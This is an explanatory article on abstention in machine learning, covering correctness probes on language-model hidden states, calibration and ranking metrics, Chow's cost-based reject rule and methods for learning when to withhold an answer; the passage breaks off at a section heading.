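# Abstaining on the basis of calibrated correctness probabilities read from a model's internal features

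## What are a correctness probability, calibration and abstention?

Abstention, in machine learning, means withholding an answer that is too likely to be wrong. One way to estimate how likely that is uses the internal features of the model that produced the answer. Suppose someone asks a language model which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics, and the model produces "Stockholm". Before the user sees this answer, a second, much smaller model uses some of the numbers the language model computed while producing it to estimate a 70% chance that it is right. The answer is shown only if this probability meets a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 0.6, the user sees "Stockholm", but if it is 0.8, the user sees "I don't know" or the question goes to a person.

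In 1957, long before language models, C. K. Chow analysed the option to decline in pattern recognition. Much of the vocabulary below comes from later work on image classifiers and applies to language models with little change.

### The base model and the classifier that reads it

The base model is the model whose answers the abstention rule accepts or withholds. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of often several thousand numbers called activations. Each hidden state also draws on the tokens before it, so the one at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the hidden state at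 that token, before the model had written any of its answer. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, instead average a layer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer.

The correctness classifier is a small model that takes these internal features as input. Many papers call it a probe, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines as a small classifier trained on the frozen activations of a larger model. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

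$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, the classifier has 4,001 adjustable values, compared with billions in a typical base model. Training fits these values to past answers known to be correct or incorrect and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

The quantity that the classifier estimates is the correctness probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as

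$$\eta_h(x) = \Pr\big(h(X)=Y \mid X=x\big),$$

where $h$ is now the base model, $x$ the input and $Y$ the true answer. Factual questions need a little care here. Stockholm either hosted the 1912 Games or it did not, so a base model that always gives the same answer to the same question is right with probability one or zero. The 0.7 describes the classifier's limited information. Among the answers that look like this one to the classifier, about seven in ten should be right. A classifier with more to go on might return 0.95 for the same answer, and there need be no error in either number.

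A correctness classifier is only one source of confidence scores, a term that covers any number used to rank answers from most to least trustworthy. The cheapest comes from the base model's output. The model gives each possible answer $k$ a raw value $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these values into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax confidence is the largest of them:

$$\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

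On multiple-choice questions, the possible answers are just the option letters. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) calls this score the default for such questions because it takes no computation beyond producing the answer. For an answer of several tokens, practitioners often multiply the token probabilities. The formula doesn't guarantee that the results are probabilities of being right, even though they look like them. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used softmax confidence only for ranking and made no claim about its absolute values.

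A language model can also state its confidence in writing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) collects this stated confidence in a second turn, in which the model reports the probability that its earlier answer is correct. The reply depends heavily on how the model is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in two ways, once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of five labels ranging from certainty to no idea. The rank correlation between the two sets of replies was 0.126, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little room to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

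### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an abstaining system as a pair $(f,g)$. The function $f$ supplies the answer, and $g$ equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it replies "don't know". In practice, $g$ compares a confidence score with a threshold $t$. Chow's rule sets the threshold according to how bad errors and abstentions are.

The table shows an example with ten answers, sorted by score. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the system gives that answer and every answer above it, and withholds the rest.

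| Answer | Score | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.60 | right | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.50 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.40 | right | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.40 |

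Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. With $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the formulas for a set of $n$ answers are

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge t\}}{n},\qquad \text{selective risk}(t)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge t,\ y_i=0\}}{\#\{i: s_i\ge t\}}.$$

Six of the ten answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.6 and a system that never abstains has a risk of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.65, the system gives only the top five answers. One of them is wrong, so the selective risk is 0.2 at a coverage of 0.5. A stricter threshold can increase the risk. At 0.75, the system also withholds answer 5, which is right, so the selective risk rises to 0.25.

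The trade is often a good one on real data. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) used softmax confidence to rank a network's predictions on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset with a hundred classes. The error rate was about 0.29 for all the predictions and about 0.06 for the more confident half. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 614 answers from a language model that runs its text through the same layers repeatedly. At 70% coverage, a classifier with access to hidden states and surface features gave 92.6% accuracy (a selective risk of 7.4%), against 88.4% (a selective risk of 11.6%) for surface features alone.

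### Measuring the order of the answers

A threshold picks out one row of the table. To judge a confidence score before anyone has settled on a threshold, researchers plot selective risk against coverage for all the rows and take the area under the resulting curve, the AURC. For a finite set of answers sorted from the highest score to the lowest, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as

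$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i,\qquad R_i=\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}(1-y_j).$$

Each $R_i$ is an entry in the last column of the table. Their average is 0.189, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this average as an estimate of the expected error rate when coverage is chosen at random, with every level equally likely. The average can therefore mislead when a system is meant to answer at least 80% of questions, because it mostly reflects coverages that the system will never use.

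AURC also mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the base model. Even an ideal score, one that placed all six right answers above all four wrong ones, would have to let errors in once the right answers ran out. Its AURC would be

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac17+\frac28+\frac39+\frac4{10}\right)=0.113.$$

Geifman and colleagues subtract this floor and call what remains the excess AURC, which for the ten answers is 0.076.

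AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates the ranking in a different way. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out that a tie earns half credit:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

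Here $n_R$ and $n_W$ count the right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 each score above all four wrong ones, those at 0.70 and 0.60 each score above three, and the one at 0.40 scores above two. So 20 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

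### Measuring the numbers themselves

None of this requires 0.7 to mean seventy per cent. Calibration does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Calibration is perfect if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid \text{score}=p)=p.$$

The probability is defined over a population of questions, so a score is calibrated only with respect to a particular body of data. Calibration may fail under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data on which the correctness classifier was fitted.

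A finite test set cannot check the definition directly, because hardly any two answers share exactly the same score. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by putting answers with similar scores into groups. Within each group $b$ it compares the average score, $\text{conf}(b)$, with the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(b)$, and it weights the gaps by group size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

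Splitting the ten answers at a score of 0.55 gives two groups. The upper group has six answers with an average score of 0.80, and five of them are right, so the gap is 0.833 − 0.80 = 0.033. The lower group has four answers with an average score of 0.35, and one of them is right, so the gap is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06.

The number of groups can change the ECE considerably. With ten equal intervals instead of two, the ECE of the same ten answers rises to 0.34, because most groups then hold a single answer and their accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Larger samples reduce this effect but don't remove it. For a classifier on hidden states and 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of groups and the number of answers.

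The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.1665, and again lower is better. Squaring gives confident errors more weight. The wrong answer with a score of 0.80 adds 0.64 to the total of 1.665, which is more than a third.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. It splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty (*EpiCaR*, 2026). The calibration term is the average squared gap between score and accuracy within the groups. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the base model's accuracy, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With the split at 0.55, the three terms give 0.0047 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.163.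 The full Brier score is 0.1665, and the small difference comes from variation among scores within the groups.

### Why calibration and ranking can come apart

If all ten answers instead get a score of 0.6, they fall into one group whose average score and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Adding more groups would not change this, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out, because all the answers would stay in the same one. Yet the score is useless for abstention, because a threshold accepts every answer if it is at or below 0.6 and none if it is higher.

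Squaring the original scores, by contrast, makes them far too low but keeps their order. For example, 0.95 becomes 0.9025 and 0.20 becomes 0.04. Because the order is the same, AUROC and AURC don't change.

| Scores | ECE, split at 0.55 | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.1665 | 0.83 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 (ties in random order) |
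| Original, squared | 0.17 | 0.198 | 0.83 | 0.189 |

Squaring the scores still changes which answers pass if the threshold stays the same. At a threshold of 0.65, five answers pass with the original scores but only three with the squared ones. If the threshold is lowered to 0.65², about 0.42, the other two pass again.

Subramani and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an estimator that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, far worse than that of the constant score. With a threshold of 0.5 it releases every right answer and withholds every wrong one, but with a threshold of 0.9, which a high-stakes use might require, it never releases an answer.

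Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence by AUROC, which measures only ranking, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and a scale-dependent measure would give it a lower score for that. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) regards a measure of ranking alone as less interpretable and less useful in deployment. The choice depends largely on how the number is used. If it is only compared with a threshold tuned on past answers, the order is nearly all that matters, but a doctor who reads "0.9" beside a diagnosis needs it to mean that the diagnosis has a nine in ten chance of being correct.

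Two scores can rank forecasts equally well but differ in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events with a correctness classifier on the model's layer 21 hidden states. Over 3,020 forecasts, the AUROC was 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the classifier, but the classifier was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, its forecasts came true only 70% of the time.

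In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the weaker score had the lower ECE. They compared two scores on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One was stated confidence, given as one of the five labels and converted to a probability, and the other was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 with ten groups, but only half the resolution, 0.032 against 0.064. It stayed close to the overall success rate, much like the constant 0.6, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 0.5 after calibration. Agreement had the better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and resolution, at 0.147 against 0.171 (lower is better).

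## When should a classifier withhold an answer?

A classifier should withhold an answer when giving it has a higher expected loss than withholding it. Chow (1957) applied this rule to machines that read printed characters, such as the numerals and symbols in magnetic ink on business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, which worn printing and electrical noise could distort enough to make a 4 look like a 9. The machine could name a character or reject the signal, in which case a person might inspect the document. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints this paper and Chow's 1970 sequel, which describes how errors fall as rejections rise.

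### The rule for a single input

Suppose that an error costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a correct answer costs nothing. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. If the system answers $k$, it is wrong with probability $1-p_k(x)$, and this is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class. Rejection costs $c$ whatever the input is, so the system should answer only if

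$$1-\max_k p_k(x)\le c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \max_k p_k(x)\ge 1-c.$$

Minimising the expected cost of each input separately also minimises the average cost over all inputs. With $c=0.2$, a system should name a character only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct. At exactly 80%, answering and withholding have the same expected cost. The rule in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) answers in that case, while the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) withholds.

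With $n$ classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least $1/n$, so choosing it has an expected loss of at most $1-1/n$. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the optimal system therefore never abstains if the penalty $c$ for abstaining exceeds this value, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for the ten digits. An open question has many possible answers, so a language model may still do best to abstain on some questions even at $c=0.7$. It should then give any answer with at least a 30% chance of being right, as a contestant might in a quiz where wrong answers do little harm.

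### How errors fall as rejections rise

Chow's 1970 paper describes what happens as the rule becomes stricter. The system rejects every input whose top probability is below $1-t$, where $t$ is the largest chance of error allowed in an answer. For the costs above, the best choice is $t=c$. Let $R(t)$ be the share of all inputs that the system rejects and $E(t)$ the share that it answers wrongly. The coverage is then $1-R(t)$, and the selective risk is $E(t)/(1-R(t))$.

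The error rate follows from the rejection rate alone. Lowering the parameter from $\tau$ to $\tau-\Delta\tau$ makes the system reject some inputs that it previously answered, namely those with a top probability between $1-\tau$ and $1-\tau+\Delta\tau$. If $\Delta\tau$ is small, a fraction of about $\tau$ of these answers were wrong. The errors removed by this step therefore amount to $\tau$ times the increase in the rejection rate. Adding up all the steps between 0 and $t$ gives

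$$E(t)=-\int_0^t \tau\,dR(\tau).$$

The minus sign is there because $R$ falls as $\tau$ rises.

For a worked example, take two classes and suppose that the top probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The share of inputs below $1-t$ is $R(t)=1-2t$, so $dR=-2\,d\tau$ and

$$E(t)=\int_0^t 2\tau\,d\tau=t^2.$$

The last column of the table gives the mean cost $E(t)+cR(t)$ when a rejection costs 0.2.

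| $t$ | Answers need a probability of | Rejected | Wrong, of all inputs | Selective risk | Mean cost at $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | none answered | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean cost is lowest at $t=0.2$, as the rule requires. At that threshold, the system rejects 60% of the inputs and gets 10% of its answers wrong, so errors make up 4% of all inputs. The mean cost is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for answering everything and 0.20 for rejecting everything.

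The selective risk at $t=0.2$ is 0.1, half of $t$. Each answer has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, and most have a lower chance. Chow proves the general inequality $E(t)\le t\,(1-R(t))$, so the selective risk never exceeds $t$. In this example, a confidence threshold of 0.8 is enough for 90% of the given answers to be right. A threshold of 0.9 would be much stricter than necessary, halving the coverage from 0.4 to 0.2 to reach a selective risk of 0.05.

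The parameter $t$ is also the rate of exchange between errors and rejections. From the integral,

$$\frac{dE}{dR}=-t.$$

Near $t=0.5$, every hundred additional rejections remove about fifty errors and fifty correct answers. When $t$ has fallen to $0.1$, a hundred more rejections remove only ten errors. Returns diminish for every optimal rule, whatever the distribution of the data, because the rule rejects the worst inputs first. With $n$ classes, a hundred rejections remove at most $100(1-1/n)$ errors, because even a pure guess is right $1/n$ of the time.

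At $t=0$, the system answers only when it is certain. Chow's 1957 paper includes such an error-free machine, which names a character only if no other character could have produced the signal. This requires the noise to be limited enough that some signals have only one possible source. Most questions put to a language model offer no such guarantee, so the model could reach an error rate of zero on them only by giving no answers.

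Because the error rate follows from $R$, an engineer can calculate it from inputs without known answers, provided that the probabilities are correct. Fukunaga and Kessell developed this idea in a 1972 paper, also in Agrawala's collection. With no rejections, the expected error rate is the average of one minus the top probability. This average varies less from sample to sample than a count of actual errors, and in the two-class example its variance is one ninth as large. When Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the parameters of the distributions from a sample, however, the calculated error rates were too low.

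### From class probabilities to one correctness probability

Chow's machine chose the character as well as whether to reject. A correctness classifier does only the second job, since the base model has already chosen the answer. Let $p(x)$ be the correctness probability of this answer. Giving it has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$ and withholding it costs $c$, so the best decision is to give it only if

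$$p(x)\ge 1-c.$$

The decision to withhold an answer does not depend on the probabilities of the other possible answers. This matters a great deal for a language model, which could answer an open question in countless ways. The decision requires only the probability that one particular answer is right, which the correctness classifier estimates.

However, the correctness rule can do worse than Chow's rule if the base model did not choose the most probable answer. Suppose that its answer has a 15% chance of being right, that another answer has an 80% chance, and that abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3. Chow's rule would give the other answer, with an expected loss of 0.2. The correctness rule can only keep or withhold the base model's answer, so it would withhold it, with a loss of 0.3. It is therefore optimal only among rules that cannot replace the base model's answer with another.

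What the rule can achieve also depends on the internal features that the classifier reads. For a given set of features, the lowest mean cost that any rule can reach is

$$\mathbb E\big[\min(1-p,\;c)\big].$$

Suppose a classifier's features don't distinguish two equally large groups of answers, one 95% right and the other 45% right. Every answer then has a correctness probability of 0.7, and at an abstention loss of $c=0.2$ the system withholds them all, for a mean loss of 0.2. With features that separate the groups, it can give the answers in the better group, at an expected loss of 0.05 each, and withhold the rest, which reduces the mean loss to 0.125. Additional features can never increase the minimum expected loss, because the classifier could ignore them, but they don't always reduce it. If the abstention loss were only 0.04, the threshold would be 0.96 and the system would withhold both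 groups with or without the better features.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The true correctness probability is never available in practice. Chow warned in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to obtain. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and that errors in the estimates significantly affect the results. The size of this effect can be calculated.

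Let $q$ be the estimate of $p$ for some answer. Giving the answer costs $1-p$ and withholding it costs $c$, so the two costs differ by $|p-(1-c)|$. If $p$ and $q$ lie on the same side of the threshold $1-c$, the system makes the same decision as it would with the true probability, and the estimation error costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, the system makes the worse decision and pays the whole difference. The average extra cost is therefore

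$$\mathbb E\Big[\,|p-(1-c)|\;\mathbf 1[\text{$p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of }1-c]\Big].$$

When $p$ and $q$ are on opposite sides, the threshold lies between them, so the distance from $p$ to the threshold cannot be greater than the distance from $p$ to $q$. It follows that

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\mathbb E\,|p-q|.$$

An abstention rule thus loses no more on average than the average error of its probabilities.

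Estimation errors usually add far less loss than the bound allows. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an answer's true probability of being correct is 0.85. An estimate of 0.99 does no harm, because the system still gives the answer. An estimate of 0.75 or 0.10 makes the system withhold it, and either one adds 0.05 to the expected loss. In the two-class example, suppose every estimate is 0.1 too high, capped at 1, so that the average estimation error is 0.09. A threshold of 0.8 then lets through every answer with a true probability of at least 0.7, which raises the mean loss from 0.16 to 0.17. This increase of 0.01 is about a ninth of the bound.

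The bound also has a version in terms of the Brier score. The true probabilities would give the lowest expected Brier score, and the classifier's own score exceeds it by $\mathbb E[(p-q)^2]$. The average absolute error is at most the square root of this excess, so a classifier whose Brier score is 0.01 above the minimum loses at most 0.1 per input on average. We cannot calculate the excess directly from data because the minimum is unknown. Still, the bound shows that accurate probabilities everywhere are enough for good abstention, even though an error causes a loss only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

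*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a different threshold for each class as a partial remedy. If a character reader's probabilities for the digit 4 are always 0.1 too high and the others are correct, a threshold of 0.9 for 4 and 0.8 for everything else gives the same decisions as applying a threshold of 0.8 to the true probabilities. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also learns a separate threshold for each class. Neither approach can help if the estimates rank the answers within a class in the wrong order, because any single threshold then either lets through some of the worse answers or withholds some of the better ones.

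### Gains, losses and test scores

A right answer often has a value of its own. Suppose that it brings a gain $G$, that an error causes a loss $L$ and that abstention causes a loss $A$. Giving an answer with correctness probability $p$ is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average, and withholding it is worth $-A$. The system should give the answer if $pG-(1-p)L\ge -A$, which rearranges to

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{L-A}{L+G}.$$

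With $G=0$, $L=1$ and $A=c$, this is the threshold $1-c$ again. Chow's 1957 paper contains the same formula in terms of the costs of misreading, rejecting and correctly reading a character. If correcting a misread digit costs a bank $10 and having a clerk inspect a digit costs 50 cents, the threshold is $(10-0.5)/10$, or 0.95. The threshold stays the same if all the costs are measured in cents, or if a fixed fee of a dollar is added for every document.

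The formula also applies to rewards. If a system earns 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining, then $G=1$, $L=1$ and $A=-r$, and the threshold is

$$\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

If the reward for abstaining is $r=0$, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Raising the reward to 0.5 raises the required probability of being right to 0.75, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. These thresholds maximize expected reward, but a model trained with these rewards may not learn to follow them.

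Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. Here $L=A=0$, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always worthwhile, however poor its chances. A test can instead announce a confidence target $\theta$, for instance by telling a language model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. To make this the best strategy, the test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $\theta/(1-\theta)$ for a wrong answer. The threshold is then

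$$\frac{\theta/(1-\theta)}{\theta/(1-\theta)+1}=\theta.$$

A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, a target of 0.75 requires 3, and a target of 0.9 requires 9. Without the announcement, the model would have no basis for choosing the threshold that maximises its expected score.

All of this assumes that every error is equally bad. Chow pointed out that reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, and his 1957 paper assigns a separate loss to each combination of true character and reading. The machine computes the expected loss of every possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest. A single correctness probability is not enough for this calculation because it doesn't indicate which error is likely. It is enough if the loss $L$ is known for each question in advance, for example because some questions concern drug doses and others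 film titles. The system can then compare the probability with a different threshold for each kind of question.

### Fixing a rate instead of a cost

Often nobody can put a number on the harm an error does. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* describes two models that don't need one. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a minimum accuracy for the answers given, and the system answers as many inputs as it can while meeting it. A contract that promises 95% correct answers sets this kind of limit on selective risk. In the bounded-coverage model, the user sets the minimum coverage, and the system makes its answers as accurate as it can. A hospital with enough staff to check only 200 scans a day has a coverage requirement, because the system must answer the rest.

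When coverage is fixed, the best rule is still a threshold on the probability of being right. Chow proved this in 1957. Suppose another rule rejects the same share of inputs but answers some below the threshold. It must then reject an equal share above the threshold. Swapping the two groups keeps the rejection rate the same and reduces the number of errors, so the other rule was not the best.

A similar argument works for a limit $\rho$ on selective risk. Each answer with a chance of error below $\rho$ creates slack, and each answer with a chance above $\rho$ uses it up. To give as many answers as possible, the system should give all the answers of the first kind, then use the slack on those whose chance of error exceeds $\rho$ by the least. This again produces a threshold, although the system may have to give only some of the answers that fall exactly on it. Suppose that half the answers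 are certain to be right, the other half have a correctness probability of 0.7, and the limit is 0.1. Giving only the first half provides less coverage than the limit allows, and giving everything produces a selective risk of 0.15. The best option is to give the first half and a random half of the rest, for a coverage of 0.75 and a selective risk of exactly 0.1.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* derives optimal strategies for both models, for any number of classes and any loss. In practice, it recommends learning a suitable uncertainty score on top of a trained classifier, so that the user can trade risk against coverage by changing the threshold without retraining. For a fixed base model, a correctness probability can serve as this score under all three requirements.

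The three requirements can lead to different thresholds when the inputs change. In the two-class example, a cost of 0.2, a coverage of 0.4 and a selective risk of 0.1 all lead to a threshold of 0.8. Suppose the inputs become harder, and the top probability is now spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. If the user resets the threshold to meet each original requirement, the results are as follows.

| Requirement | New threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
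|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention costs 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Coverage of 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Selective risk of at most 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | none answered |

Only the first threshold stays the same. With a fixed coverage, the system still answers 40% of the inputs but makes nearly twice as many errors, and with a fixed selective risk, it stops answering altogether. Choosing a requirement therefore also means choosing what to sacrifice when conditions get worse. Someone who sets a coverage or a selective risk still accepts some number of abstentions for each error avoided, but that number depends on the data and may change without their noticing.

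A limit on the overall rejection rate can also hide large differences between groups. Guan and colleagues compared Pietraszek's method, which limits the total share of rejections, with their own, which limits rejections separately for each of two classes. An abalone dataset they used had 335 positive examples and 3,842 negative ones. With the limits at 30% and both kinds of error weighted equally, Pietraszek's method rejected 73% of the positive examples and 27% of the negative ones, while the method with separate limits rejected 28% and 29%. Among the positive examples that each method did classify, Pietraszek's got 26% right and the other got 83% right. If the positive class were a disease, rejecting 73% of positive examples and misclassifying most of the rest would be hard to accept, even with the total rejection rate close to its limit.

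### Learning the decision without the probability

Thresholding an estimated probability requires more information than the decision needs. At $c=0.2$, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both exceed $1-c=0.8$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues argue that the decision depends only on which class is most probable and whether its probability exceeds $1-c$. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, with limited data, one should not solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one. Probability estimates can be unreliable if the model is too simple for the data or, like many neural networks, highly flexible.

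Their alternative trains classifiers with some errors weighted more heavily than others. It uses $K$ binary classifiers, one for each class, to predict whether the probability of that class is above $1-c$. The system rejects the input if no classifier gives a positive output. When $c$ is below 0.5, at most one class can have a probability above $1-c$, so ideal classifiers never conflict.

A fixed base model needs only one such classifier. Compared with the best decision for each answer, giving a wrong one wastes $1-c$, and withholding a right one wastes $c$. Minimising the average cost is therefore the same as minimising

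$$(1-c)\Pr(\text{given and wrong})+c\,\Pr(\text{withheld and right}).$$

At $c=0.2$, letting a wrong answer through counts four times as much as withholding a right one. A binary classifier trained with these weights can learn directly when to withhold an answer. It can also use loss functions that don't produce probabilities, and some of these had an advantage in experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues when the training labels were noisy.

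*On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) describes Bartlett and Wegkamp's earlier method for two-class problems, which modifies the hinge loss used to train support vector machines. The method uses three straight pieces instead of the usual two, with slopes that depend on the penalty for abstaining, so changing the penalty requires retraining the classifier. With a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, only the threshold has to change.

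Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the direct approach to many classes. They proved that several training objectives lead to the lowest possible penalty as the amount of data grows, provided that the penalty for abstaining is at most half the penalty for an error. One of their methods gives every class a code of plus and minus signs and learns one function for each position in the code. It abstains if any function's output is too close to zero. With 1,024 classes, this method needs only ten functions, while a comparable guarantee without the option to abstain would take at least 1,023.

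Cortes and colleagues trained two functions together, one to classify and one to reject. Ni and colleagues report that they did so because a threshold on the classifier's own output is too restrictive when the available classifiers cannot represent the true one. A separate rejector can withhold answers in a region where the classifier is confidently wrong. This worked well for two classes, but Ni and colleagues found a problem with more than two. The ideal rejector depends only on the top probability, but the joint training objectives they studied also depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

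They made the problem explicit for exponential losses. These objectives contain two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and with $K$ classes the rejector can be correct only if

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}=(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)\frac{1-c}{c}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta}{\alpha}=2\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}.$$

The conditions are the same for two classes, but for ten classes and $c=0.2$ the ratio would have to equal both 20 and 4, which is impossible. In their experiments, thresholding the probabilities of a model trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss worked better than joint training. They left open whether another joint objective might work, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues mention a later one by Mozannar and Sontag that treats rejection as an additional class.

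This obstacle does not arise for a correctness classifier on a fixed base model. The base model's answer is either right or wrong, however many other answers it could have given, so the rejector's problem has only two outcomes. The rejector can also use hidden states that the base model's output doesn't fully reflect, which gives it much of the freedom that Cortes and colleagues wanted. We can therefore either train a classifier for a particular $c$ or estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and the reasons to estimate the probability are mainly practical. A classifier trained for $c=0.2$ identifies the answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, but it would need retraining to identify those that are at least 95% likely. An estimated probability works for any value of $c$, including values that differ from one question to the next, and a person can read it when deciding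 whether to rely on an answer.

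## How is the correctness classifier built?

Building a correctness classifier requires graded answers from the base model, often thousands. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers that reasons in writing before it answers. They had the model answer about 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and it got 73.5% right. On 1,000 new questions from the same dataset, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.948 and an ECE of 0.015.

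### Collecting and grading answers

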